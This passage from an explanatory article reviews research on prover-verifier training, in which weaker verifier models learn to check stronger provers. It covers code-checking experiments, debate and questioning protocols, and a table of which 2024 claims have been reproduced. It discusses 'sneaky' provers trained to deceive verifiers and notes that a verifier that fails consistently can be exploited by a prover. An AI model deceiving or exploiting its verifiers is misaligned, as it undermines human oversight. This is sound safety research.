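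In their second task, which was closer to real use, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its written specification. For each programming problem, the researchers took two human-written solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them. The median change was seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of training.

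Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The two questioning protocols did best, with accuracy gains of around 11%. The researchers also ran the trained models ten times on each test program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had fewer of these consistent failures than the verifier trained alone, and the protocol that questions two provers had the fewest. This count matters for safety because a verifier with good average accuracy may still fail consistently on some inputs, which a prover can exploit.

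The gain of 11% probably overstates the value of asking questions. The lone verifier began by rejecting too many programs, and the researchers used expert iteration, which finetunes a model only on its successful attempts. Half of the programs have bugs, so if a verifier rejects 95% of the buggy programs and 80% of the correct ones, about 83% of its successful attempts are rejections, and training on them reinforces its tendency to reject.

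When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the true labels during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate. The effect on the other protocols' average accuracy was small and mixed, but all of them had fewer consistent failures. Checkability training should avoid this problem, because its verifier always learns from the true labels on a balanced set of solutions.

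The original training scheme also hurt debate. The debater arguing that the program was wrong needed to point to only one bad line, while the other had to defend the whole program. The verifier learned to reject very often, and debate improved once the researchers corrected the training.

These experiments support the general idea that a weaker model can learn to check more with a stronger model's help, but they don't reproduce checkability training. The prover argued about a program that someone else had written, and the researchers used no reinforcement learning in the code experiments. They also didn't test whether people found anything easier to check. Hammond and Adam-Day conclude in their conference slides that their new protocols do well but that training algorithms still need much work. OpenAI supported the research with a grant and credits for using its models, so it was not wholly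 independent of the company.

Hammond and Adam-Day also point to a 2024 study in which Arnesen and colleagues trained models to argue for answers to reading-comprehension questions. This training made the judge more accurate in debates but not in consultancy, which is closer to checkability training because the judge sees one side at a time. The verifier in checkability training may have improved because, unlike that judge, it learns from earlier deceptions.

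### Has OpenAI used the method in a released model?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said that it used this method to train any released model, but press reports about a "universal verifier" have encouraged the idea that it trained one this way. Shortly before GPT-5 came out, the tech news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI was increasingly using a system by that name to rate model responses automatically, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. It also reported that OpenAI had used the system in the model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

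The use of an automatic grader doesn't show that a model had checkability training, because any reward model rates responses automatically. The report doesn't mention a verifier weaker than the prover, or a prover trained to deceive the verifier. A company that only wanted accurate ratings would have good reason to use the strongest grader it could afford, and a strong grader may put little pressure on a model to write clearly.

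### Where the 2024 claims stand

The table covers only work outside OpenAI. "Untested" means that no published experiment seems to have tested the claim. It doesn't suggest that the claim is false.

| Claim from 2024 | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility tax: checkability training gives up accuracy compared with training for correctness alone | Reproduced | Kim and Lee found a larger loss with different models, but its cause is unclear |
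| Verifier robustness: later verifiers are harder to fool | Partly reproduced | The sneaky prover fell short in round 4, but nobody trained separate attackers |
| Choice of reward: SRC works better than CGC | Untested | Kim and Lee used a reward based on SRC and didn't compare it with CGC |
| Verifier size: training fails if the verifier is too small or as large as the prover | Untested | Kim and Lee compared two sizes informally in their translator game |
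| Role separation: training stalls when the two roles develop distinct styles | Untested | Nobody has repeated the discriminator test |
| Human legibility: training against a small verifier makes solutions easier for people to check | Untested | Neither Kim and Lee nor Hammond and Adam-Day used human judges |
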